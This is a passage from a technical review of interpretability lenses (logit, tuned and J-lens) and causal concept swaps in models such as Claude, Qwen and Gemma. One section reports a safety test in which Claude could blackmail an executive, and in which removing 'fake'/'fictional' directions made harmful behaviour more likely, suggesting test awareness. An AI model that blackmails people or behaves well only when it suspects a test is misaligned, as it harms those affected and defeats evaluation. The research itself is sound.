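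For $h$ = (0, 2), the product $Ah$ is (2, −2). Layer 2 therefore adds (1, 1), and the final state is (1, 3), as before. The table shows what three methods return when decoding the state after layer 1.

| Method | Vector decoded | Probabilities: France, Paris, the |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | (0, 2) | 0.12, 0.87, 0.02 |
| Jacobian, $I + A$ | (2, 0) | 0.87, 0.12, 0.02 |
| Affine map fitted to the final state | (1, 3) | 0.12, 0.88, 0.00 |

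The logit lens returns "Paris", which is the wrong reading of layer 1 because that layer has stored only the country. This mistake would look like excellent evidence for the refinement view, since the correct final answer seems to be in place one layer early. The Jacobian swaps the two coordinates, so applying it before the readout undoes the change and gives "France".

The affine map also returns "Paris". It predicts the model's output perfectly, but it gives the wrong content for layer 1. It swaps the coordinates, as the Jacobian does, then adds $b$, which layer 2 adds on every prompt, so it would return "Paris" with a probability of 0.98 even for an empty activation, (0, 0).

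### Derivatives and regression

In this example, the constant $b$ accounts for the whole difference between the fitted map and the Jacobian. Nanda makes a wider point that also applies to the matrix. He treats the tuned lens as a kind of linear regression. The comparison is loose, because the tuned lens is trained to match the model's output probabilities instead of its final state, but it is still useful. A regression estimates what usually ends up in the final state when the model currently represents basketball, including related ideas that later layers have yet to compute. A derivative measures what the model would become more likely to output if it represented basketball very slightly more strongly. Nanda argues that this change is too small to trigger the further computation, so the derivative captures only what is already there.

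This seems to conflict with Yan and colleagues' result that the average derivative equals the regression slope when activations are normally distributed. Their result treats the final state $y$ as a function of the activation $h$ alone. In a transformer, later layers also read the activations at earlier positions, which we can call $c$. If $h$ and $c$ are jointly normal, the same lemma gives the regression slope as

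$$W^* = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\partial y}{\partial h}\right] + \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\partial y}{\partial c}\right]\mathrm{Cov}(c,h)\,\mathrm{Cov}(h)^{-1}.$$

The first term is the average derivative. The second is the influence of the other positions, to the extent that $h$ predicts what they contain. For example, the activation at the end of "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" may so far record only that a sport is needed. A regression can still raise the scores of popular sports, because later attention usually fetches one of them, but the average derivative does not include this effect.

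Nanda's claim that the Jacobian involves no further processing is still too strong. If layer 2 turned every stored country into its capital on every prompt, the derivative would include that step and the J-lens would return "Paris" too. Averaging over prompts removes computation that the model performs on only some prompts, but not computation it performs on all of them.

### A comparison on known intermediate concepts

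Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts where they knew in advance which intermediate concept the model needed. The sets covered multi-step questions, associations, translation between languages, order of operations in arithmetic, rhyming poetry and misspelled words. Every target was a single token, and they looked for it at one chosen position in each prompt.

A lens recovers a concept at $k$ if it ranks the concept among its top $k$ tokens in at least one layer, and *pass@k* is the share of concepts it recovers. To get one score per lens, Gurnee and colleagues plotted pass@k against the logarithm of $k$ and measured the area under the curve. A lens that always ranks the concept first scores 1. If $k$ ran from 1 to 100, a concept whose best rank was 10 would contribute one half, because 10 is halfway between 1 and 100 on a logarithmic scale.

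The J-lens scored highest on all six sets. It was slightly ahead of the logit lens on multi-step questions and associations, and well ahead on the other four. The tuned lens came last and recovered almost nothing on associations and poetry. In those two sets, the next token at the chosen position was a full stop or a line break, so a lens trained to show the next token had little chance of scoring well.

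One of their examples is an indirect request for the colour of Mars. The J-lens returned "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successively higher layers. The logit lens found "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers but returned fragments such as "vah" below layer 58. The tuned lens returned "red" from layer 38 upwards, though "Mars" appeared further down its list at some layers. Gurnee and colleagues think the tuned lens uses early signals to predict what kind of word the answer will be and then returns the most likely word of that kind, much as the regression argument would predict.

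The order reversed when Gurnee and colleagues scored the lenses on how closely their outputs matched the model's next-token distribution. The tuned lens was best at every depth, as expected from its training, and the J-lens was worst through most of the network. They consider this a strength of the J-lens because they want to see the computation that leads to the output.

Neither ranking is enough to decide between the refinement and shared-channel views. A lens scores well on the next-token test if it shows the output, but on the six sets it has to show something else. Someone who thinks that middle layers hold drafts of the output will find the next-token test more natural. Results on the six sets do show that the lens that best predicts the output can be the worst at finding a concept the model likely needs along the way.

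It is less clear how much of the J-lens's lead comes from correcting coordinates. The J-lens also counts effects on later tokens, and Nanda attributes most of its lead over the logit lens to that, because versions restricted to one position were only slightly better than the logit lens. But Yan and colleagues' same-position lens did nearly as well as their full version. The scoring may also understate the benefit of better coordinates. Nanda reports that Anthropic's researchers, judging by eye, found even the same-position version better than the logit lens in somewhat earlier layers. A score that accepts a hit at any layer doesn't capture this advantage if the concept is still readable in later layers, where the logit lens works well.

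The J-lens's inventors made the comparison and chose the tasks. Nanda and two colleagues tried to repeat it on Qwen 3.6 27B, using new prompts suited to that model and leaving out the tuned lens. They reproduced the J-lens results on translation and misspellings. Scores on associations were poor, but Nanda counts that set as a success because relevant words ranked well above others. The replication failed on poetry and arithmetic, possibly because of experimental error or because Qwen is a weaker model.

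### The tuned lens's constant in early layers

Gurnee and colleagues also examined why the tuned lens predicts the output better than the logit lens in roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5. The two lenses gave very different readouts there, yet their directions for the same token had a cosine similarity of about 0.9. Those directions depend on the tuned lens's matrix but not on its constant vector, or *bias*. When they removed the bias, the KL divergence between the two readouts fell almost to zero.

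The matrix therefore had almost no effect, and the tuned lens improved on the logit lens in these layers by adding the same vector to every activation. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the lens was ignoring its input. Strictly, only the added vector was independent of the input, since the activation still enters the sum. Training usually starts each matrix at the identity, so a matrix that barely changed could also mean that the lens was trained too little.

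This weakens the evidence for drafts in the earliest layers. A lens that ignores its input would return common words, like those Gupta and colleagues found among Pythia's first guesses, and the tuned lens on Sonnet 4.5 nearly ignored its input. The gap between the two lenses' perplexities in early layers also can't be used to measure hidden predictions until someone subtracts the constant's contribution.

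The finding concerns one model, and Gupta and colleagues used others. It also does not apply to the later layers. The plausible near-misses in the middle of GPT-2 came from the logit lens, which has no fitted constant. A simple check would be to feed each tuned lens the average activation of its layer and compare the result with its readouts on real text, since only the part that changes from one text to another can be the model's draft.

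### An independent comparison on Minerva-7B

In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, Davide and Collovà (2026) compared the J-lens with the logit lens on Minerva-7B-Instruct, a 32-layer model trained on Italian and English. They gave the model 125 prompts, made by wording a falsehood related to each of 25 facts in five ways. The model accepted the falsehood most readily when the question took it for granted, as in asking how many inhabitants London, the capital of France, has.

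Minerva gave a measurable wrong answer on 29 prompts. Davide and Collovà called a prompt suppressed if the true answer still ranked in the top ten at layers between 61% and 94% of the model's depth. With the same layers, positions and cut-off, the J-lens found 25 suppressed prompts and the logit lens found 21. For the four prompts the logit lens missed, the true answer ranked 8th or 9th with the J-lens and between 17th and 21st with the logit lens.

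All four disagreements favoured the J-lens, but if the lenses were equally good, all four would still favour the same lens one time in eight (p = 0.125). The result agrees with Anthropic's but adds only weak evidence for it. Davide and Collovà don't report how often either lens finds a target word that should not be there, so some of the extra hits could be accidental. They fitted their J-lens to only 100 sequences and did not test a tuned lens.

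The counts at other depths tell us more about coordinates:

| Depth | Found by J-lens | Found by logit lens | Prompts on which they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–35% | 14 | 12 | 10 |
| 35–61% | 23 | 20 | 5 |
| 61–94% | 25 | 21 | 4 |
| 94–100% | 17 | 15 | 2 |

The lenses disagreed less in layers closer to the output, as expected if the coordinates converge there. In the first third of the layers, the J-lens alone found the answer on six prompts and the logit lens alone on four, which Davide and Collovà interpret as noise. However, at one position in a question about the Mona Lisa, the J-lens showed the names of rival painters 16% of the way through the model, where the logit lens showed nothing relevant.

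### Are the early layers empty or only unreadable?

Gurnee and colleagues leave this question open. The early layers probably don't represent some concepts, such as the intermediate result of a sum, which a model can't represent before computing it. Nanda points to a check by Anthropic's researchers, who estimated directions for such results from average differences between activations, without the J-lens. Those directions worked in the same bands of layers as the J-lens directions. The experiment with blended country names also showed a change near the depth where the readouts become intelligible, but the earlier layers could still hold something that could be named.

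The lens itself may also be unreliable. In the early layers of Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens directions for the whole vocabulary occupy only a small part of the available space, so the lens has few ways to tell tokens apart. Multiplying many matrices together could have this effect whatever the activations contain. If each layer strengthened one direction by 10% and left another unchanged, the first would grow about 45-fold relative to the second over forty layers. Ostrow and colleagues show that the J-lens favours directions whose effects grow from layer to layer, so it could overlook content whose effects don't grow.

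Davide and Collovà trained a simple classifier on Minerva's activations to detect whether a prompt contained a false premise. On facts not seen in training, its accuracy peaked at 77%, at 32% of the model's depth, and fell to about 61% in the layers where the lenses worked best. The first third of the model therefore contains information about whether a statement is true, though that information need not take the form of a word. The classifier also wrongly flagged 4 of 20 true premises.

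A lens that made the early layers readable might settle the question. Blank and colleagues' *R-lens* changes how the derivatives are computed so that fewer errors build up over many layers. *U-Space* (2026), a study of how uncertainty arises in language models, reports that the R-lens gives cleaner readouts in earlier layers but did not improve results there on the study's own task.

Wang and Reid argue that the J-lens can be informative even when it fails, because its matrix comes from the model's own derivatives and not from training a decoder. A failure shows that no single average map carries the early content to the output in readable form. The model could still carry that content by routes that differ from prompt to prompt and cancel in the average. To find out, researchers would need to estimate directions for early concepts without any lens, then use them to replace one concept with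 another in the first third of the network. If the model's answers changed to match, the early layers did contain the content. Failed replacements would be harder to interpret, because the estimated directions might be wrong.

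## Does the model use what a lens displays?

Replacing one concept with another is also a natural test in the middle layers, where the lenses return readable words. Suppose a model is working out how many legs a web-spinning animal has, and "spider" tops the readout in a middle layer. If the model uses that content, replacing it with "ant" should change the answer from eight to six. If the answer stays the same, the word was decodable but the model didn't depend on it, a possibility already raised in research on probes.

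### How a swap works

Ablating a direction shows only whether the output changes. A swap comes with a prediction of the new output, and mere damage is unlikely to turn a spider's eight legs into an ant's six. The swap in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* takes the J-lens vectors of a source concept $s$ and a target concept $t$, places them side by side in a matrix $V = [v_s\; v_t]$, and computes

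$$c = V^{+}h, \qquad h' = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big).$$

$V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$. It gives the amounts $c$ of the two vectors whose combination is closest to the activation $h$. The function $\sigma$ swaps the two amounts. Any part of $h$ at right angles to both vectors does not change.

In a two-dimensional example, suppose "France" is (1, 0) and "Italy" is (0.6, 0.8), which overlap, as related words tend to. The activation (2.6, 0.8) is 2 parts "France" and 1 part "Italy". The swap makes it 1 part "France" and 2 parts "Italy", which is (2.2, 1.6). Its dot product with "France" falls from 2.6 to 2.2 and its dot product with "Italy" rises from 2.2 to 2.6, so a lens would now rank "Italy" higher. If the activation also had a value of 5 in a third dimension, the swap would leave that value unchanged.

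Gurnee and colleagues sometimes double the change, which in this example would leave no "France" and 3 parts "Italy". They usually make the swap at every token position and over a range of layers.

### Earlier tests

Belrose and colleagues tested the tuned lens in 2023 with a method they called *causal basis extraction*. It looks for the directions that matter most to the lens and then checks whether they matter to the model. Write $f(h)$ for the lens's readout and $r(h, v)$ for the activation after its component along $v$ has been set to the average value. The influence of $v$ on the lens is

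$$\mathrm{influence}(v) = \mathbb{E}_h\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(h)\,\|\,f(r(h,v))\big)\big].$$

The method finds the direction with the largest influence on the lens's prediction, then the most influential direction at right angles to it, and so on. Belrose and colleagues then removed the same directions from the running model and found that those with a larger effect on the lens tended to have a larger effect on the model's output. This supports the tuned lens as a whole, but it is little evidence about any particular readout, because the directions need not correspond to words.

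In *Hopping Too Late* (2024), Biran and colleagues studied two-step questions, such as who is married to the performer of a certain song. They found that models work out the intermediate entity, here the performer, in fairly early layers and look up the answer later. When a model answered incorrectly, copying an activation from a later layer back into an earlier one often corrected the answer. The second lookup may therefore start too late, after the layers that store the needed fact. However, the researchers used a lenient measure, counting a question as corrected if any choice of layers worked.

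### Changing the hidden step in Claude

In the spider example, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" and swapped the concept "spider" for "ant" inside the model. The top answer changed from 8 to 6. They then repeated the swap on 50 two-step questions, choosing each replacement at random from the same category as the original concept. The answer that fitted the replacement ranked first in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

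Two other cases involve a rhyme and a choice rather than facts. Sonnet 4.5 completed a couplet about a soldier marching into the night with a line ending in "the coming fight", and "fight" was readable before the line began. When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light", the line ended in "morning light", so the edit also changed the word before the rhyme. In the second case, the prompt told the model that its last choice, A, had made it either happy or sad, and asked it to choose A or B. The readout at the final full stop contained words such as "repeat" after the happy outcome and "switch" after the sad one. Swapping this content between the two prompts reversed both choices. Nanda finds this case particularly convincing because he sees no reason for the model to guess "repeat" or "switch" as the next token after a full stop.

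These swaps resemble the France-to-Italy test, which could show whether layers refine an estimate or carry out successive steps. The later computation mostly followed the replacement, as expected if layers carry out successive steps. But holding a swap in place over many layers also cancels any restoration of the original by those layers, so the experiments on Claude can't show whether the layers would have restored it.

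If a concept in the stream is available to many components, one swap should work for many questions. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by making the same swap, such as France for China, in prompts about a country's capital, language and continent. They did the same for months, animals and number words. The answer that fit the new concept ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the change. Country swaps worked in 42 of 48 trials and number swaps in none. Most failures left the original answer in place, and failures were concentrated in trials where the source concept's J-lens vector was only weakly active before the swap. The model may handle small numbers in some other way, or it may hold them in directions that don't match the J-lens vectors for number tokens.

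Researchers can use the same methods to compare lenses by their effects rather than their readouts. On two-step questions, removing the J-lens direction for the intermediate concept changed the output distribution about twice as much as removing the logit-lens or tuned-lens direction for the same word, as measured by KL divergence. KL divergence measures any change to the output, including damage. The swaps are a more specific test, and they also succeeded substantially more often with J-lens directions on all three Claude models.

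### Splitting a concept into two parts

A successful swap shows that a J-lens direction can steer the model, but other directions that represent the same concept might do so just as well. Gurnee and colleagues therefore derived concept vectors without the lens. For each concept, they recorded the activation just before Claude's reply to "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracted the average over 100 other concepts. They split each vector into a J-space part, built from up to 16 J-lens vectors, and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for only 6% to 7% of the vector's variance.

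They tested both parts on a task in which Claude thinks of something, such as a sport, and then names it. A trial succeeded if the swap brought a different sport into the top five outputs. For two-step questions, they derived the vectors from prompts that implied the same intermediate concept in different ways. The J-space part then used up to 25 J-lens vectors and held 10% to 15% of the variance. A trial on these questions succeeded only if the new answer ranked first.

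| What the swap exchanges | Naming a chosen item | Two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| Plain J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept vector | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with J-lens coordinates held at their original values | 0% | 6% |

The naming result follows partly from how J-lens vectors are defined. They are the directions that promote words, so a remainder without them should be poor at making the model say the word. The researchers also scaled all the edits in that task to the same size. In a real concept vector with 7% of its variance in the J-space part, the remainder is about 3.6 times as long as that part, so the equal scaling understates the remainder's natural strength. A related experiment partly addresses the scaling problem. When the researchers added concepts to the stream and asked Claude what it detected, the remainder produced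 few correct reports even at several times the strength.

The two-step results are better evidence because the answer is not the concept's own name. The J-space part did as well as the plain J-lens vectors. The much larger remainder did less than half as well, though its 28% is still too much to ignore.

The experiment in the last row of the table tests whether the remainder works on its own or only by causing later layers to write the concept into the J-space. Holding the J-lens coordinates at their original values blocks the second route, and most of the effect disappeared. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the remainder acts through the J-space. But if the original concept is China and the replacement is France, the held coordinates still represent China at every layer while the remainder represents France. This conflict could mask a weak independent effect of the remainder.

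### The same word in four tasks

A decoded word can matter for one purpose and not for another. The clearest example uses eight short passages whose language is obvious but never stated. One is in Spanish, and the swap replaces "Spanish" with "French" at the tokens of the question that follows. Claude then answers "French" when asked to name the language. Its answer changes from García Márquez to Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author who wrote in the language, and from the peseta to the franc when asked for the currency used before the euro.

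Two other tasks were hardly affected. Claude still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and noticed when a French sentence interrupted the text. "Spanish" was readable about equally often in all four tasks, so the readouts alone would not have shown which tasks were affected.

The swap did not change the passage, so the model could have continued it in Spanish by attending to the Spanish words. The result fits that explanation as well as Gurnee and colleagues' broader claim that automatic processing bypasses the J-space. In their second experiment, they made the swap at every position. They gave Claude text with lines of roughly equal length and used the swap to replace numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties. When asked for the length of a line, Claude answered 65 instead of 46. When asked only for the first letter of that number, it answered S instead of F. But when it continued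 the text, it still broke the lines in the same place. No numbers were readable during the continuation, so there was almost nothing to swap. The unchanged line breaks are therefore good evidence that the model keeps count in some other form, but they do not test whether the model leaves a readable number unused.

They also removed J-space content by deleting the ten most active J-lens directions at each position over a range of layers. They kept the directions for the intact model's ten most likely next tokens, so that the deletion wouldn't simply suppress the next word. With the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions dropped from near perfect to near zero. The deletion barely affected multiple-choice knowledge questions, sentiment classification and finding answers in a supplied text. On translation, summarisation and several other tasks, it brought Sonnet 4.5 well below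 the smaller Haiku 4.5. It hurt performance on maths problems much less when the model could write out its steps, presumably because the text then held the intermediate results.

This pattern is hard to predict. Recalling trivia without options suffered, yet Gurnee and colleagues class one-step factual recall as automatic. They acknowledge that their classification doesn't always match intuition, and suggest defining automatic processing as processing that is independent of the J-space. That would make the claim that automatic tasks bypass the J-space true by definition, so the useful evidence is which tasks bypass it.

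A direction's role can also vary with depth. In 63 prompts that each hinted at a concept, such as France, removing the concept's J-lens direction in the last part of the middle band made Claude less likely to name the concept under any instruction. After the direction was removed in the first part instead, Claude could still name the concept, but when told to name a different one, it wrongly gave the original about five times as often. Removing the direction for another concept of the same kind had a much smaller effect. Claude apparently needed the early content to avoid the word rather than to produce it.

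### Is "France" only a shifted "Paris"?

The main rival explanation of the two-step swaps is that no second step takes place. In his commentary in Dehaene and colleagues, Nanda considers the prompt "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is". Perhaps the direction for "Paris" is roughly the direction for "France" plus a general direction for capital cities:

$$v_{\text{Paris}} \approx v_{\text{France}} + v_{\text{capital}}, \qquad v_{\text{Rome}} \approx v_{\text{Italy}} + v_{\text{capital}}.$$

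Because $v_{\text{Rome}} - v_{\text{Paris}} \approx v_{\text{Italy}} - v_{\text{France}}$, an edit that moves the activation from France towards Italy also moves it from Paris towards Rome. The model might have computed in parallel that the prompt is about something French and that the answer should be a capital, and then added the two results.

For example, let "France" be (1, 0, 0), "Italy" (0, 1, 0) and the capital direction (0, 0, 1), so that "Paris" is (1, 0, 1) and "Rome" is (0, 1, 1). The activation (2, 0, 1) has a large France component and a smaller capital component.

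| Activation | France | Italy | Paris | Rome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before: (2, 0, 1) | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| After swapping France and Italy: (0, 2, 1) | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| After swapping Paris and Rome: (0, 2, 1) | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The answer changes from Paris to Rome although nothing has looked up a capital. The linear account can be tested because, in this example, swapping the country and swapping the capital produce exactly the same activation. If the account is right, the two swaps should work equally well at every layer. If the model instead finds the country first and then looks up its capital, swapping the country should work at some layers where swapping the capital doesn't yet, because the later lookup would overwrite the swapped capital or add to it.

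Gurnee and colleagues ran both swaps over different ranges of layers in Sonnet 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth. Nanda accepts this as evidence against the linear account, and against the simpler possibility that "France" and "Paris" just have similar directions. The comparison covers only trials in which the swap succeeded, and because the 17% is a median, the linear account could still hold for some individual questions. But a real second step is now the better explanation for Claude's two-step answers in general.

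### The replication on Qwen

The same comparison gave a different result in the replication on Qwen 3.6 27B by Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, who fitted their J-lens with 25 prompts. They checked readouts and also measured how much a swap raised the probability of the new correct answer. They compared swaps of the intermediate concept's English word with swaps of its Chinese equivalent, of the answer itself, and along logit-lens directions. The translation results held up for both swaps and readouts, but the poetry and arithmetic results again failed.

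They also repeated some of the other experiments. Swapping the item the model was about to name had a weak effect in the right direction, and telling the model to hold a concept in mind worked moderately well. The layers fell into bands, but less cleanly than in Claude.

The most important result here is on two-step facts, where swapping the intermediate concept had a weak effect. Alone, this would have looked like a modest replication, but swapping the answer always worked better, so the experiment gives no evidence that Qwen used the country to find the capital. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and included linearly related pairs such as France and Paris. This is plausible, since a model can store easy facts in a way that needs no second step. Questions written with two steps can therefore fail to test two-step reasoning.

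Nanda considers the paper's core claims replicated, and says he already expected models to have a working memory of this kind. A less sympathetic reader would say that two of the six tasks were clear successes and that the results of the other four were explained afterwards. If those explanations are right, tests should show an advantage for swapping the intermediate concept on harder two-step questions with Qwen, and on easy ones with a model that has to look up the second fact.

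### Editing one activation in Gemma

In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) present a viewer that lets a user read any activation with the logit lens or the J-lens, edit it, and rerun the layers above. They tested the 34-layer Gemma-3-4B-it on prompts such as "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". An earlier Anthropic study found that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses Texas as an intermediate step in answering this prompt, and that substituting California for Texas changes the answer from Austin to Sacramento.

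Their swap replaces the old word instead of exchanging two words. With $d_o$ and $d_n$ as directions of length 1 for the old and new words, it is

$$h' = h - (h\cdot d_o)\,d_o + s\,\lvert h\cdot d_o\rvert\,d_n.$$

The strength $s$ was 2 for simple lookups and 4 for two-step questions. Each edit changed one activation at one layer. The table gives the share of pairs for which the model's answer fitted the new word. The last column shows the result of copying in the whole activation from a prompt about the new word, which serves as a ceiling.

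| Question | J-lens direction | Logit-lens direction | Whole activation copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a country | 73% | 2% | 99% |
| Company behind a product | 45% | 16% | 95% |
| Capital of the state containing a city | 92% | 38% | Similar to the J-lens |
| Capital of the country containing a city | 98% | 25% | Similar to the J-lens |
| Opposite of a word | At most 7% | At most 7% | 80% |
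| French for a word | At most 7% | At most 7% | 88% |

Random edits of the same size almost never worked. After a single edit at the city's name, the layers above it could still have restored Texas from the word "Dallas", but they rarely did. This result fills a gap in the Claude experiments and counts against the strong form of the refinement view, although an edit of strength 4 may be hard for later layers to undo.

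The results agree with Anthropic's finding that J-lens directions are better than logit-lens directions for changing what the model reasons from, but the ranking reversed for changing what the model says. When Zahedi and colleagues pushed the activation at the last token towards a word, the logit-lens direction made the model say that word at least 90% of the time from about layer 7, while the J-lens direction needed layer 22 or higher. Which lens is more causal therefore depends on the purpose of the intervention and where it is made.

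The lens swaps failed on opposites and translations, but copying the whole activation worked. The activation therefore contained the word's content and the model used it, but neither lens supplied the right direction. Many of these words ranked far down in the J-lens readout at their own positions. Words with more dictionary senses ranked worse, perhaps because the lens averages over contexts in which such a word has different effects. So a failed swap is weak evidence that a model doesn't use a concept, unless the lens could read the concept at that point.

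"Texas" appears in two places, which is the finding most relevant to ordinary readouts. The J-lens ranked the state in its top five from a median of layer 7 at the city's name and layer 23 at the last token, where the capital appeared later. Swapping the state at the city's name redirected 92% of answers. The same swap at the last token produced the new capital for at most 8% of pairs, and on the Dallas question it made the model answer "California". Zahedi and colleagues conclude that the model computes the capital from the state at the city's name and doesn't use the second "Texas".

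That conclusion may be a little too strong. The capital appears only a few layers after the state reaches the last token. An edit that adds four times as much "California" could also make "California" the output before any lookup took place. But the experiment shows that the same word, read with the same lens in the same prompt, can have very different effects at two positions.

The result for cities outside the United States is harder to interpret. At the last token, the capital became readable no later than the country for 77% of these questions, as one would expect if the model had memorised each city's capital. Yet swapping the country redirected 98% of answers. Either the model uses the country, or the directions for countries and their capitals are linearly related, as Nanda suspects for Qwen. Swapping the capital at the same position would help to distinguish these explanations, but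 Zahedi and colleagues don't report that comparison. Their two-step tests also cover only one small model and 55 questions that it answered correctly.

When Gemma answered questions with step-by-step reasoning, the J-lens often ranked the final answer highest before Gemma had written any of the steps. This happened for 92% of correctly answered one-fact questions and 43% of those that needed two facts, but 5% of puzzles about putting objects in order. A plausible wrong answer ranked highest at most 5% of the time on the one-fact and two-fact questions. Nobody has yet changed the early answer to see whether the final answer changes too, so the written steps may still have been necessary.

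### Edits that damage the model or change its words

An edit can change behaviour simply by disrupting the model. Nanda's group met this problem with Chinese tokens meaning roughly "what does this mean", which appeared in Qwen's readouts at ambiguous sentences. Given "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", the unedited model explained the pun. When the group steered against those tokens, the model praised the nutritional value of eggs instead. Across several such prompts, the same steering made Qwen recognise puns, rhymes and wordplay less often.

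For each prompt, however, the group had used the strongest edit that left the model coherent, and a model close to that limit may miss a pun for many reasons. Removing the direction without pushing past zero was largely ineffective, as was steering at a single position. Nanda thinks the tokens probably play a role, but says it is always hard to rule out that steering breaks the model. He expects errors in J-lens directions to matter more for edits than for readouts, because a strong push along an imperfect direction also amplifies its errors.

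Random edits of equal size are a useful but lenient control, since most random directions miss everything the model is using. A stricter control is to remove a different concept of the same kind, as Gurnee and colleagues did in the test of avoiding a country's name. Small edits are also less suspect, and the simple lookup swaps in Gemma changed the activation by only 1% to 5% of its length.

Long replies also make the effects of an edit harder to interpret, because each word the model writes becomes input for the next. In one of Anthropic's safety tests, Claude finds material it could use to blackmail an executive, and words such as "fake" and "fictional" appear in the readouts. Removing the directions for these words made harmful behaviour more likely. Claude may have privately recognised the test and behaved well because of it. But the edit also makes Claude less likely to write that the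 scenario is fake, and a reply that never mentions this may continue differently for that reason alone. Nanda still expects some effect beyond what Claude writes, because the unedited model didn't resort to blackmail even in replies that never mentioned a test.

An experiment could separate the two explanations by blocking those words from the model's output while leaving its activations unchanged. If blackmail became as common as it did after the ablation, word choice would account for the effect. The short factual answers avoid this problem because a model that replies "6" instead of "8" has written nothing between the question and its answer.

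## What decoded words show about a model's language, knowledge and awareness

An intervention can show that a model uses a decoded word on a particular kind of prompt. Researchers often want to draw broader conclusions, which usually go beyond what the readouts support. When English words appear in the middle layers during a translation from French to Chinese, they ask whether the model thinks in English. When the right answer appears there but the output is wrong, they ask whether the model knew the answer. When "fake" appears during a safety test, they ask whether the model recognised the test.

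### English words between French and Chinese

The best-known evidence on language comes from *Do Llamas Work in English?* by Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024). They studied Llama-2, a family of Meta models whose training text was about 90% English. To test translation from French to Chinese, they used prompts that contained no English. Each prompt listed four French words with their Chinese equivalents, added a fifth French word, such as "fleur" ("flower"), and stopped just before its Chinese translation. In other tasks, the model had to repeat a word or fill a gap in a sentence. At each layer, Wendler and colleagues used the logit lens to compare the probability of the correct Chinese word with that of its English equivalent.

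In roughly the first half of the layers, neither the English word nor the Chinese word had a noticeable probability. The English word's probability then rose well above the Chinese word's, but in the last layers the Chinese word overtook it.

In the second phase, only a small share of Llama-2's activation lay along the directions of output tokens. To Wendler and colleagues, this suggested that the middle layers hold a concept rather than a word in any language, so the model may not be translating the French word into English and then the English word into Chinese. They concluded that this "concept space" lies closer to English than to other languages.

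In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) used activation patching to test whether a model represents a concept the same way across languages. They copied activations from one translation prompt into another and could change the concept the model expressed without changing the output language, or the language without changing the concept. They also averaged the activations for one concept over several languages and inserted the average, which slightly improved translation. If the model used unrelated codes for the concept in each language, averaging them should have made translation worse.

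This is good evidence that languages share a representation, but it doesn't show that the representation is neutral, because averaging over languages would be just as harmless if every language used a code based on English.

*Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (Schut, Gal and Farquhar, 2025) makes a stronger case for English. On sentences in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin, the logit lens tended to return words that carry much of the meaning in English before it returned them in the target language. Schut and colleagues also steered the models by adding directions to their activations, and directions computed from English text worked better than those computed from text in the language of the prompt. The steering result doesn't depend on decoding, so it can't be a product of the lens. But in a model trained mostly on English, English text may yield cleaner directions even if the concepts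 belong to no language.

### How a French word can decode as English

Nanda, in the commentaries by Dehaene and colleagues, gives a reason to distrust the English readouts. A lens could rank the English word first even if the model has no separate English step, provided that the vectors for a word in different languages are similar or the English ones are larger.

Suppose the unembedding row for "flower" is (1.5, 0) and the row for "fleur" is (1, 0.5). The rows point in similar directions, with a cosine of 0.89, but the English row is longer. Suppose also that a middle-layer activation is (2, 1), which is twice the French row. The logit lens gives "flower" a score of 3 and "fleur" 2.5, so the English word ranks higher even though the activation points in the direction of the French one. If a later layer adds (0, 2), the scores become 3 and 3.5, and the French word ranks higher. A chart of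 these readouts would show English changing to French, even though the model never used an English word.

The J-lens corrects for changes of coordinates between layers, but it doesn't remove this problem. Its token vectors for the same word in two languages may still point in similar directions and differ in length. Fitting the lens mostly on English text would add a bias towards English, because a shared concept will usually have led to an English word in that text. So the J-lens's high scores on translation prompts in Claude, which Nanda's group reproduced on Qwen, show that it can recover the expected concept, but not which language the concept belongs to. The swaps that worked on those prompts have the same limitation, since an edit along the English word's direction also moves the activation along any similar direction.

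Qwen's readouts often contain Chinese words even when the prompt is English. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, needed a list of 15 English terms and 35 Chinese ones to detect words meaning "false" in Qwen's J-lens readouts. It seems more plausible that the same activation scores well on words from both languages, and that training determines which of them rank highest, than that Qwen thinks partly in Chinese about English sentences. A decoded word therefore probably doesn't reveal the language of thought.

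Ambiguous words could provide a better test. English uses "spring" for both a season and a metal coil, while French has "printemps" for the season and "ressort" for the coil. If a model passes through the English word when it translates "printemps" into Chinese, it should sometimes produce the Chinese word for a coil, particularly when the prompt gives little context. Translating through a concept of the season shared across languages would not cause that mistake.

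The evidence so far supports the claim that some models trained mostly on English represent a word's meaning in a form shared between languages, and that before the last layers this form tends to score higher on English tokens than on others. It doesn't show that these models form an English sentence, or even an English word, as a step in the calculation. A decoded language name also isn't necessarily a step in choosing the output language, since swapping "Spanish" for "French" in Claude changed its answers about a passage but not the language in which it continued the passage.

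### Better answers before the last layer

Claims about hidden knowledge often start from *Overthinking the Truth* (2023), in which Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt gave models worked examples of text classification before a test question. In some prompts, the examples had the wrong labels. In the early layers, logit lens readouts were about equally accurate whether the labels were right or wrong. After a certain layer the accuracies diverged, and with wrong labels accuracy fell in the later layers, so stopping the model partway gave better answers than letting it finish.

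Some attention heads in the late layers contributed to the damage by attending to the false examples and copying their labels. Removing a few of these heads reduced it. The middle-layer answers are hard to attribute to the decoder, because the logit lens has no trained parameters and only had to rank a few label words.

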